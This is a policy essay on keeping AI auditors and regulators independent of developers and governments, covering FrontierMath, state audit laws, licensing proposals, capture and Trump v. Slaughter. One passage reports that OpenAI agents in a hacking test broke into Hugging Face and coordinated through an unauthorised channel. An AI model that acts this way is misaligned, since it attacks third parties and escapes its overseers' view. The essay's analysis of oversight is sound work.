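Most outside testers have far less access than METR and Apollo, and rarely see a model's training data or code, as *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* notes. More access makes testers less likely to miss a dangerous ability or to report one that isn't there. Europe's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word, so instead of refusing an unwelcome evaluation, a company can weaken it by limiting access.

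### The dispute over FrontierMath

FrontierMath shows how a client can influence a test without changing the results. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, released this collection of very hard mathematics problems in November 2024. It first disclosed that OpenAI had paid for the work on December 20, the day OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had solved about 25 percent of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than a few percent.

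OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on them, and that a separate set of problems remained hidden from OpenAI. Some mathematicians who had written problems complained that they had not known about OpenAI's role. Epoch's contract had kept it from disclosing the partnership earlier, and Epoch admitted that it should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them.

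In April 2025 Epoch tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released to the public, and it solved only about 10 percent of the problems. The released model differed from the one OpenAI had announced and probably used less computing power on each problem, so the lower score does not prove that OpenAI cheated, and nobody has shown that it trained on the answers. But people who relied on the original score could not have known that OpenAI, the company with the most to gain, had paid for the test and could see most of it.

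Epoch's hidden problems were the best safeguard in the arrangement because, like a back-check, they let someone test the result later in a way the client could not prepare for. A body that lets developers fund benchmarks should require a set of hidden problems, disclose the funding on the first day, and have someone other than the developer run the test.

### Invited investigators and embedded evaluators

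In July 2026, during a test of their hacking abilities, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, examined the incident at OpenAI's invitation. Their reports appeared on the same day in August as OpenAI's own. METR reported that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack and that they had communicated through an unauthorised channel.

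These findings embarrassed OpenAI, so the investigation was clearly more than a public relations exercise. But OpenAI chose the investigators and held most of the records of what its agents had done. Hugging Face provided a partial check because it had its own logs and had disclosed the attack before OpenAI traced it to OpenAI's agents. An incident confined to OpenAI's computers would not have had this outside check.

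The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes, has a stronger position because it doesn't need the airline's invitation and can compel it to hand over evidence. For METR and Redwood, readers would want to know who set the deadline, which records the investigators requested but did not get, and whether OpenAI could edit the text before publication. Investigators could answer these questions in a standard statement at the front of every report.

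In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to the idea, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it. An evaluator working there every day could notice a problem weeks before an annual auditor arrived, and could see models the company uses internally and may never release.

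Even with such a pledge, the company can select the evaluators, decide which meetings they attend, delay their reports and end the arrangement, unless it signs away these powers. Daily contact also makes evaluators more likely to befriend and sympathize with company staff. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations resident inspectors at power plants for similar reasons, but it employs them itself and moves them to other plants after several years. AI companies could come closer to this by letting an outside body appoint the evaluators for a fixed term, and by allowing evaluators to take an unresolved warning to a regulator without the company's permission.

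### The Illinois audit law

Illinois's SB 315, which will require annual audits from 2028, is the first law of its kind in any American state. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the requirement unique, because the California and New York laws that Illinois otherwise followed do not contain it. The requirement covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

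Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer hires the auditor every year and may pay it, but cannot make the payment depend on the results. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor must have access to all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents the developer has published. The auditor's report must describe its methods, name everyone who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest.

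These rules are useful, but the act does not define "financial interest", and its ban applies to the auditing organisation. The report need only disclose the conflicts of individual staff, so a staff member who owns shares in the developer could apparently take part in the audit. The act does not expressly stop an auditor from selling consulting services to the developer, as Arthur Andersen did to Enron, and it does not address shares in competitors.

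The act also does not limit how long an auditor may serve or restrict a developer from dismissing one. A developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. A developer that expected a critical report might end the contract before the auditor finished and hire someone else. The act bans materially false statements about compliance, but it would not clearly require the developer to tell anyone about the first auditor. Illinois could close this gap by making developers report every dismissal to the state, with the reasons, and by letting the departing auditor reply.

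State officials also depend on the developer for the findings. The developer receives the report first and makes the redactions, and the act guarantees the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency only a redacted copy. The developer may also restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on its premises. There are good security reasons for these restrictions, but they make it harder for a second team to check the audit.

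The audit's scope is also limited. The auditor assesses the developer's internal controls and its compliance with the act, which includes following the safety framework that the developer wrote for itself, so a company could pass by following a weak framework. If it fails to comply or has no audit, the penalty is at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of that revenue. In Gujarat, honest reports mainly changed the behaviour of plants that faced closure.

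### California's two laws and the White House accord

California has focused on deciding who is qualified to audit. Its SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on September 9, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) and *AB 1405* (2026).

SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme in which "independent verification organizations" assess AI models, according to a California State Senate press release. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* says the state's Government Operations Agency will write the requirements for selecting and regulating these organizations. Who assigns the work, who pays and who can end a contract therefore depend heavily on the agency's rules. An earlier version of the bill, described in a California State Assembly analysis, would have given the job to a new commission that could set procedures for suspending auditors or ending their registration.

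It also matters whether the scheme's designers are independent. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, as the bill's source, and one of Brundage's co-authors works at Fathom. People who want more auditing may well know best how to organise it, but the agency should also hear from people who would neither conduct nor undergo the audits.

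CIO Dive reports that AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) examined a 2025 version of the bill, under which members of the public could report an auditor's misconduct and the programme would cost the state $5 million to $10 million a year to run. Complaints help when outsiders can tell that an audit was bad. In AI, they are a poor substitute for back-checks because the people best placed to spot a false report usually work for the developer or the auditor.

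The register may also cover fewer frontier audits than its name suggests. A 2025 analysis by the California State Assembly defined a "covered audit" as one that a state statute requires an independent auditor to perform. If the final law kept that definition, the register might not cover assessments done under the voluntary scheme.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House accord, which calls for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, so a signatory could replace an auditor it disliked without breaking any law. Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord, and that person could ask companies to accept auditors they did not choose. Companies might well agree, because an administration can harm a company that refuses, but the arrangement would last only as long as the president remained interested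 in it.

None of these rules adopts all three of the main changes from Gujarat, and Illinois adopts none of them:

| Rule | Does an outsider assign the auditor? | Does a central pool pay? | Does someone re-check the work? | Who can dismiss the auditor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New system in Gujarat | Yes, at random | Yes, at a flat rate | Yes, 20 percent of readings | Not the plant |
| Illinois SB 315 | No, the developer chooses | No, the developer pays | No | The developer, without stated limits |
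| California SB 813 | Depends on the agency's rules | Depends on the agency's rules | Depends on the agency's rules | Depends on the agency's rules |
| California AB 1405 | No, it registers auditors | Unclear | Complaints from the public, in the 2025 version | Unclear, though the state controls the register |
| White House accord | No binding rule | No binding rule | No binding rule | The company, in practice |

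### Adapting the Gujarat changes to AI

Random assignment is harder in AI because there are few qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model thoroughly. Some of them will have conflicts of interest with any given developer, but a public agency could still draw at random from the rest. The shortage might ease if the work paid well, since more audit firms volunteered for the new system in Gujarat than it could use.

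A new auditor also needs months to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where such learning is expensive. A non-renewable three-year term would give an auditor time to learn and would remove the $2 million reason for leniency in the earlier example. The developer should be able to ask for a replacement only if it shows the agency that the auditor was incompetent, leaked secrets or acquired a conflict of interest.

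Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* comes closest to the central pool. It proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum convening the founding members and providing the first money. An auditor paid by such a fund would not depend on any one developer but could still depend on the industry, because the companies own the forum and may all prefer lenient audits. A public agency should hold the money and set the fees.

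Illinois's act already charges each large developer a share of the state's costs of administering the law. Before the first audits begin in 2028, legislators could extend that charge to cover the auditors' fees and let the agency that collects it choose the auditors.

Back-checks would need to sample individual tests rather than whole audits. If the state re-examined one in five annual audits, a dishonest auditor would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding detection in any year and a 51 percent chance of avoiding it for three years in a row. If the state repeated one in five tests within each audit, chosen at random, an auditor who falsified ten of them would have only about an 11 percent chance of going undetected. The checkers would need the same version of the model, so developers would have to preserve it. Government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute could do the back-checks,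 since they do not compete with private auditors for clients.

A regulator could also check AI auditors in a way that would be difficult at a factory, by occasionally giving them models with known flaws without telling them which ones. It could then base both their accuracy bonuses and their accreditation on what they found. Anthropic's researchers ran a similar test in 2025, when they trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three teams succeeded, but the fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, did not.

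## Protecting a licensing agency from the industry it licenses

Developers would have a stronger reason to influence a licensing agency than to influence an auditor, because the agency could refuse them permission to build or release a model.

### Proposals for a licence

In May 2023 Sam Altman proposed to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee an agency that would license AI development above a certain level of capability and could revoke those licences. He also asked for safety standards and independent audits, but he did not propose any way to keep the agency independent of companies like his own. When Senator John Kennedy asked whether anyone was qualified to run it, Altman offered to send recommendations.

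That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework for an independent body that would license developers of advanced general-purpose models. The framework called for strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to limit capture and the "revolving door" (the movement of staff between an agency and the companies it regulates). It left the details to later legislation.

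Their 2025 bill, S. 2938, replaced the licence with mandatory testing. According to Congress Docket, developers would have to join an Energy Department evaluation programme before deploying an advanced system and hand over its code and training data on request. Violators would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. By then Altman had changed his position, telling senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous.

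The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar comes closest to the original idea. Companies would submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a board of AI experts that would give the department "independent" advice, but it does not mention any limits on the experts' ties to developers.

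Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed requiring every AI company to hold a federal charter, which her office compares to a national bank's in *Jayapal Introduces Legislative Framework Establishing National Charter System to Rein in AI* (2026). A new authority would charter companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would approve larger ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The plan would ban companies from sharing directors or owning shares in each other, but Broadband Breakfast mentions no similar rules for the authority's staff. Having Congress approve the largest companies also seems unwise, because they can spend the most on elections and would need approval again every ten years.

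The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce license independent organisations to assess AI developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The government would have some control over who counts as an assessor, but developers themselves would not need a licence.

None of these proposals is likely to become law soon. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Congress, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* notes that Democrats also disagree about licensing and charters, and that President Trump can veto whatever passes.

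### Why an industry might want a licence

When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, Trump asked on Truth Social when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competition.

His argument starts from the state's power to do things that no company can do for itself, such as banning competitors. Established companies usually prefer controls on who may enter the market, such as licences, to cash subsidies, because subsidies attract new companies that take a share of the money.

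These controls benefit a few companies at the expense of a great many people. Suppose a licensing rule raised prices enough to cost each of 340 million Americans $15 a year, or about $5.1 billion altogether. If five developers split that money evenly, each would gain about $1 billion a year and could sensibly spend tens of millions defending the rule. Hardly any customer would study the rule, let alone campaign against it, to save $15.

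Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can offer both. Stigler concluded that, as a rule, industries acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline to start since its creation in 1938.

A licence could protect large AI developers from smaller competitors even if every requirement were sensible. An application that cost $20 million to prepare would take 0.1 percent of annual revenue at a company with sales of $20 billion, but 20 percent at a start-up with sales of $100 million. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI's Sam Altman and other executives of seeking this kind of advantage. Meta, which was giving its models away at the time, had its own reasons to oppose a licence.

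Stigler's theory explains Altman's 2023 proposal better than his later opposition to government approval. A company may welcome a licence it expects to get easily, but will fight one that could delay its next model. The theory focuses on higher prices and reduced competition, while the greater danger in AI may be an agency that approves unsafe models. An agency could make both mistakes by burdening newcomers with paperwork while approving the leading companies' models too readily. It should therefore publish how long it takes to decide each application and how often it refuses, separately for new and established developers.

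### Information, jobs and a shared outlook

Companies can also influence an agency without offering anyone money or votes. A licensing agency, like an auditor, would rely on developers for most of its information. An applicant could mislead the agency by leaving out an unfavorable result, or bury it in thousands of pages that a small staff has no time to read.

Industry can also influence an agency through its staff's hopes of a future job, but the evidence for this is mixed. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and the patents were of lower quality. But Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission and found that those who left for private law firms had generally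 been tougher in enforcement. A lawyer can impress these firms by winning difficult cases, because they want people skilled at fighting the agency. An AI developer might also want to hire the most rigorous tester in government, but a tester who hopes for the job cannot be sure of that.

In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak described how regulators can adopt an industry's outlook without any exchange of favors. He argued that they more readily accept the views of people they see as part of their own group, people with higher status, and people they know socially. Before the 2008 crisis, many American financial regulators believed, as bankers did, that sophisticated markets could largely regulate themselves. AI regulators may be especially prone to this influence because they often trained in the same university departments as the developers' staff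 and may admire their work.

This kind of capture is hard to identify, because a regulator who agrees with a company may have heard a good argument. Regulators also learn from close contact with the industry. An official who never spoke to engineers would write worse rules and miss problems that staff were willing to report. People inside the industry don't always want weaker rules. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the Sanders-Casar bill. An agency should keep talking to developers, but it should record the meetings and seek out the developers' critics, including those among their employees.

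### What counts as proof of capture

People often call a regulator captured because they dislike its decisions. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), the book in which Kwak's essay appeared. Anyone alleging capture must define the public interest in a way that others can challenge, show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this shift and worked to cause it. They also distinguish weak capture, in which the public still gains from the regulation, from strong capture, in which the public would be better off without it. Abolishing an agency makes sense only when capture is strong.

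Anthropic's draft bill shows why lobbying alone does not meet the test. Anthropic clearly acted to shape the law. The draft would override some state laws and limit who could suspend a model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The company had its own reason to want limits on suspension, because the federal government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

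But the draft would also make evaluators report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable", though weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Nobody can yet say that Anthropic has moved policy away from the public interest, because no law has been enacted and there isn't enough agreement on what the public interest requires.

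Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), which is about industry influence in the United States. The experts worried mainly that capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that put too much weight on some goals at the expense of others. They most often named these channels of influence:

| Channel | How it works | Interviews, out of 17 |
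|---|---|---:|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying and other direct persuasion | 13 |
| Academic capture | Influencing researchers, for example through funding | 10 |
| Information management | Controlling what policymakers learn | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | Benefiting from officials' deference to prestigious people | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |

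These numbers count the experts who mentioned a channel, so they do not measure how much it changes policy. The sample was small and not random, and the interviews recorded experts' beliefs without testing them against particular decisions. Experts may also have mentioned visible channels more often than private ones. Still, conflict-of-interest rules for an agency's staff would do little about agenda-setting, which could shape the agency's powers before it hired anyone.

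Political spending has grown quickly since those interviews. OpenAI's spending on federal lobbying rose from $260,000 in 2023 to $1.76 million in 2024 and roughly $3 million in 2025. Much larger sums now go into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI rules. Stigler's argument applies best to a united industry, and the AI industry is divided, at least on state laws.

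People have also moved both ways between government and the AI industry. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February 2025 and soon joined Anthropic. Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI, which supplies training data to developers, to lead the White House science office. Rishi Sunak, who set up Britain's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic in 2025. These cases show that the most senior jobs in AI oversight can lead to jobs in the industry, though they do not establish that anyone made a biased decision. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats in Congress have promised to investigate the White House's ties to industry.

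### Drug makers' fees

The FDA is a good test of what happens when companies pay their regulator. By the early 1990s the agency had too few reviewers, and companies often waited more than two years for a decision on a new drug. The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the agency charge companies fees and spend the money on reviews. In return, the agency accepted target dates for its decisions. The law expires every five years, so the agency negotiates new targets with the industry before Congress renews it.

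The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to a 2002 GAO study. The share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons was 3.1 percent in the eight years before the fees and 3.5 percent in the eight years after, a difference too small to prove much. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 were lost to drugs later withdrawn.

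The deadlines may have done some harm. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) compared drugs approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times. Those approved just before a deadline had about five times the odds of a later safety withdrawal, though withdrawals were so rare that the confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8. Agency staff disputed the data, but a larger analysis by Carpenter and other colleagues in 2012 also found more safety problems among these drugs. Reviewers may have rushed, or the difficult cases may have taken until the deadline.

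The conditions attached to the fees seem to matter more than the fees themselves, and these results do not show that paying the regulator buys approval. For the first ten years, the agency could spend the fees on reviewing new drugs but not on monitoring them after approval, so the fees paid for the service the industry wanted most. An AI agency could charge fees without negotiating its targets with developers, and it should be free to spend the money on monitoring models after release. A model should stay unreleased until the agency decides, even if the agency misses its deadline.

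### Boeing employees certifying Boeing aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long let engineers at aircraft manufacturers do some of its certification work. The agency used to appoint these engineers itself, and they reported to it. Under a system it introduced in 2005, an approved manufacturer could choose and manage them. About 1,500 Boeing employees came to act for the regulator, and an FAA office with a few dozen staff supervised them.

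Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and 79 of 91 by November 2016.

In 2020 the House Transportation Committee reported that a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a simulator, and that the pilot judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but the committee found no evidence that they told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of employees in this role, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it.

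Design errors and false assumptions about how pilots would react contributed to the crashes, along with delegation. Flying had become much safer over decades in which the FAA delegated work. The agency's acting head told senators in 2019 that doing all of that work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion.

In 2020, Congress kept delegation but changed its terms. The FAA now approves the individual employees who act for it, and it must review manufacturers' assumptions about pilots before delegating work on new safety-critical features. An AI licensing agency could similarly let developers' staff run routine tests while it tests new or especially dangerous abilities itself. The agency should choose the people who test on its behalf, have them report to it directly, and protect them from dismissal. It should also take back a delegated test whenever a developer makes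 a major change to the model.

### Choosing the agency's funding and staff

Jayapal's authority would be funded by charter fees. Relying on fees is riskier in AI than in medicine, because only a few developers would pay most of the money. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw American savings banks, got 12 to 15 percent of its revenue from one bank, Washington Mutual, which failed in 2008. Congress later abolished the regulator. If five developers paid equal fees, an AI agency that revoked one licence would lose a fifth of its fee income.

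A tax paid into the Treasury would end the agency's dependence on developers for income, but the agency would then depend on politicians for its budget. A reasonable compromise is a levy with a formula fixed in law and budgets approved for several years at a time. A developer should keep paying the levy while its licence is suspended, so that the agency doesn't lose money by enforcing its rules.

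The agency also needs its own testers. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators have discussed letting the commerce secretary send government auditors to test products. Senator Maria Cantwell's framework combines continuous testing by government and independent experts with audits before release, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. Using outside experts as well makes sense because government testers are scarce, but a regulator with no testers of its own could not tell when a private assessor or a developer had made a mistake. Government testers should be able to test the most dangerous abilities themselves and repeat a sample of everyone else's tests.

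Good testers will be hard to keep, since the main federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year and developers can pay several times as much. American law bars many senior officials from lobbying their old agency for a year, but usually lets them work for a company they regulated. A longer ban on joining any licensed developer would be a stronger safeguard but could deter applicants. Someone who could earn $700,000 at a developer instead of $190,000 in government would lose $510,000 for each extra year of waiting. A fair balance seems to be a one-year ban on joining any developer whose application the person handled, with the agency paying their salary during that year.

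Even with better pay and stricter job rules, the agency would still hear mostly from developers. Wendy Wagner and colleagues (2011) found that industry groups submitted about four-fifths of the comments on 90 federal air pollution rules, while public interest groups commented on fewer than half of the rules. Many American states address a similar imbalance by funding an advocate to represent consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller (2014) found that regulators tended to allow electricity companies lower returns in states with such an advocate.

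An advocate for the public in AI licensing would need technical staff and access to confidential applications, under the same duty of secrecy as the agency's employees. The levy could pay for the office, but someone other than the agency's head should appoint the advocate. Jayapal's plan includes a bipartisan council of state attorneys general to advise her proposed authority, and such a council could make the appointment.

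The advocate should also be able to appeal against a licence. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that, under the draft Senate negotiators discussed in September, a company could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. If only companies can appeal, the agency risks a lawsuit when it refuses a licence but not when it grants one, which gives it a reason to approve doubtful models.

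## Protecting an AI agency from political control

An agency that resists pressure from developers can still serve the interests of the government of the day. Ministers may want faster AI development for economic growth or the armed forces, and an agency that delays a model hinders that goal. They may also want to use the agency against a company they dislike.

In April 2026 Collin Burns lost his job as head of CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, less than a week after he started. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a *Washington Post* report that the White House removed him after realising he had worked for Anthropic. His old job created a conflict of interest, because CAISI tests Anthropic's models, though recusal might have dealt with it. The administration was also in a dispute with Anthropic at the time, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After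 Just Three Months*. Outsiders cannot tell whether the conflict of interest or the dispute mattered more, and his successors know they could be removed just as quickly.

### The usual protections

A fixed term lets an agency's head stay in office past an election, and staggered terms keep a new government from replacing a whole board at once. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, has five commissioners with staggered seven-year terms, and no more than three may belong to one party. Even so, an average of nearly three seats open up in each four-year presidential term, and three seats make a majority. A nine-member commission with nine-year terms, one ending each year, would let a president fill only four seats in one presidential term, unless a member left early.

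Fixed terms give members little protection if the government can dismiss them at will, so many laws allow removal only for cause. The FTC's statute lists "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office" as grounds for removal, which rules out dismissal over a policy disagreement.

A separate budget stops politicians from punishing an agency by cutting its funding, but it doesn't help when the head of the agency doesn't want to spend the money. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, without a yearly vote in Congress. In February 2025 the bureau's acting director, whom President Trump had chosen, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed no money for the next quarter.

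An agency that controls its own publications can keep a government from hiding bad news. In August 2025 Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after it published weak employment figures. He could not stop the figures from coming out, because the bureau publishes on dates it announces in advance. An AI testing institute could commit to publishing a summary of every test within 30 days, leaving out dangerous details, so that outsiders would notice if a report was missing.

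### From *Humphrey's Executor* to *Trump v. Slaughter*

For 91 years after *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), American law let Congress protect the heads of many agencies from dismissal. The case began when President Franklin Roosevelt dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into his seven-year term without citing any of the grounds for dismissal in the statute. Humphrey died, and the executor of his estate sued for his unpaid salary. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously against Roosevelt, reasoning that the FTC mainly helped Congress and the courts and did not exercise the president's executive power, so Congress could limit the president's right to dismiss its members.

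In March 2025 Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued. On June 29, 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court upheld her dismissal by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* and struck down the FTC commissioners' for-cause protection from removal.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, and that officials who use that power act on his behalf, so he must be able to remove them. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, all of which Roberts classed as executive work. The Court overruled what was left of *Humphrey's Executor*, except the principle that an agency with no executive power may be independent.

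In her dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out that the Constitution does not mention removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). The service notes that the ruling directly covers only the FTC but makes similar protections at dozens of other agencies uncertain.

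The Federal Reserve is an exception for now. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook in office while she challenges her dismissal. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) explains that the administration had not let her argue her case. The Court connected the exception to the country's early national banks, so a new AI commission probably could not claim it.

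### What protection a new AI commission could still have

Congress can still protect a body that has no executive power. In *Slaughter*, the Court accepted that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and distinguished gathering information for Congress from suing people. GAO, Congress's audit office, already works this way. Only Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term. An AI testing office on the same model could examine AI models and publish its findings even if the president objected, but it could not license or recall them.

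Compulsory testing is a harder case because an office that could fine a company for refusing to hand over a model would be enforcing a law against a private party, which the Court considers executive work. The office could instead rely on voluntary access or ask a congressional committee to issue a subpoena.

The ruling's effect on "inferior officers", who work under the head of a department or agency, is also unclear. Earlier decisions let Congress protect some of them from dismissal if they had limited duties and made no policy. A CAISI director who only tested models might qualify, and a law could let the commerce secretary appoint the director but allow dismissal only for cause. The Congressional Research Service warns that *Slaughter* casts doubt on those decisions too, and perhaps on the job protection of ordinary civil servants, including the testers.

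For a commission that issues licences, Congress can instead use voting rules, such as the minimum attendance and supermajority requirements that the research service suggests. When Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democrats, two Republicans remained, according to the National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), and the agency could carry on without an opposing vote. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes for any decision and could have at most three members from one party, a president who dismissed the two members from outside the majority party would leave the commission unable to make decisions.

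This rule would let the president paralyse the commission by leaving seats empty, but not control it through members of his own party. If the commission could only block releases, they would go ahead by default while it was paralysed, as with a lab safety board that lacks a quorum. That might suit a president who wants faster AI development. If releases needed the commission's approval, developers would press him to fill the seats. He could still look for friendly candidates from the other party, though the Senate would have to confirm them. The rule would also slow the commission's ordinary work.

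A law could leave the final decision to a federal judge, who has life tenure. Anthropic's draft bill would do this when the government wants to block a model. But the agency would still have to bring the case, and the president could order it not to. States have more freedom because the U.S. Constitution's rules on presidential power do not apply to their agencies. Illinois or California could protect an AI commissioner from dismissal if its own constitution allowed it, although Congress could override the state's AI law.

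Like a federal commission, the "auditor of auditors" that Brundage and colleagues propose could be exposed to political control. It is modeled on the PCAOB, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can dismiss the PCAOB's members at will, and the president can now probably dismiss the SEC's commissioners too, so he could indirectly control a body with similar legal powers.

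### Where today's bodies stand

None of the main government bodies for AI has the protections that the FTC used to have:

| Body | Who appoints the head? | Who can dismiss the head? | Who decides what to publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | The Commerce Department | The department and, in practice, the White House | CAISI, under the department |
| UK AI Security Institute | The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | The department, under civil service rules | The institute, under the department and its agreements with developers |
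| EU AI Office | The European Commission | The Commission, under EU staff rules | The Commission, within confidentiality rules |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | The president | The White House |

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, left after three months. A department official described Fall's appointment as interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became CAISI's acting head in July.

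A government can also ignore its experts without dismissing them. That month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of security flaws across federal agencies, and NDTV notes that CAISI was not a participant. CAISI has published assessments of Chinese models but has revealed little about its methods. An administration competing with China has less reason to publish equally critical assessments of American models. The centre did publish tests of new Anthropic and OpenAI models in late 2024, under its old name and jointly with the British institute, so confidentiality need not prevent publication.

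Representative Jay Obernolte has called for a law that would make CAISI a permanent part of NIST. Such a law would make CAISI harder to abolish, but it would protect the agency's directors only if it also limited dismissals.

Ministers can change the work of the UK AI Security Institute without an Act of Parliament, because no Act created it. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" and announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. British law requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit, which makes it harder to fill the institute with party loyalists. But civil servants must also serve the elected government, whichever party leads it, so the institute's staff may be impartial between parties without being independent of ministers.

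The European Commission created the AI Office in 2024 as part of its digital policy department. The AI Act requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", but it does not make the AI Office independent of the Commission. The Commission also decides on fines for developers of general-purpose models. The EU's treaties bar commissioners from taking instructions from national governments. This gives the office some protection from governments that want to help a local developer, but not from commissioners who want to help one.

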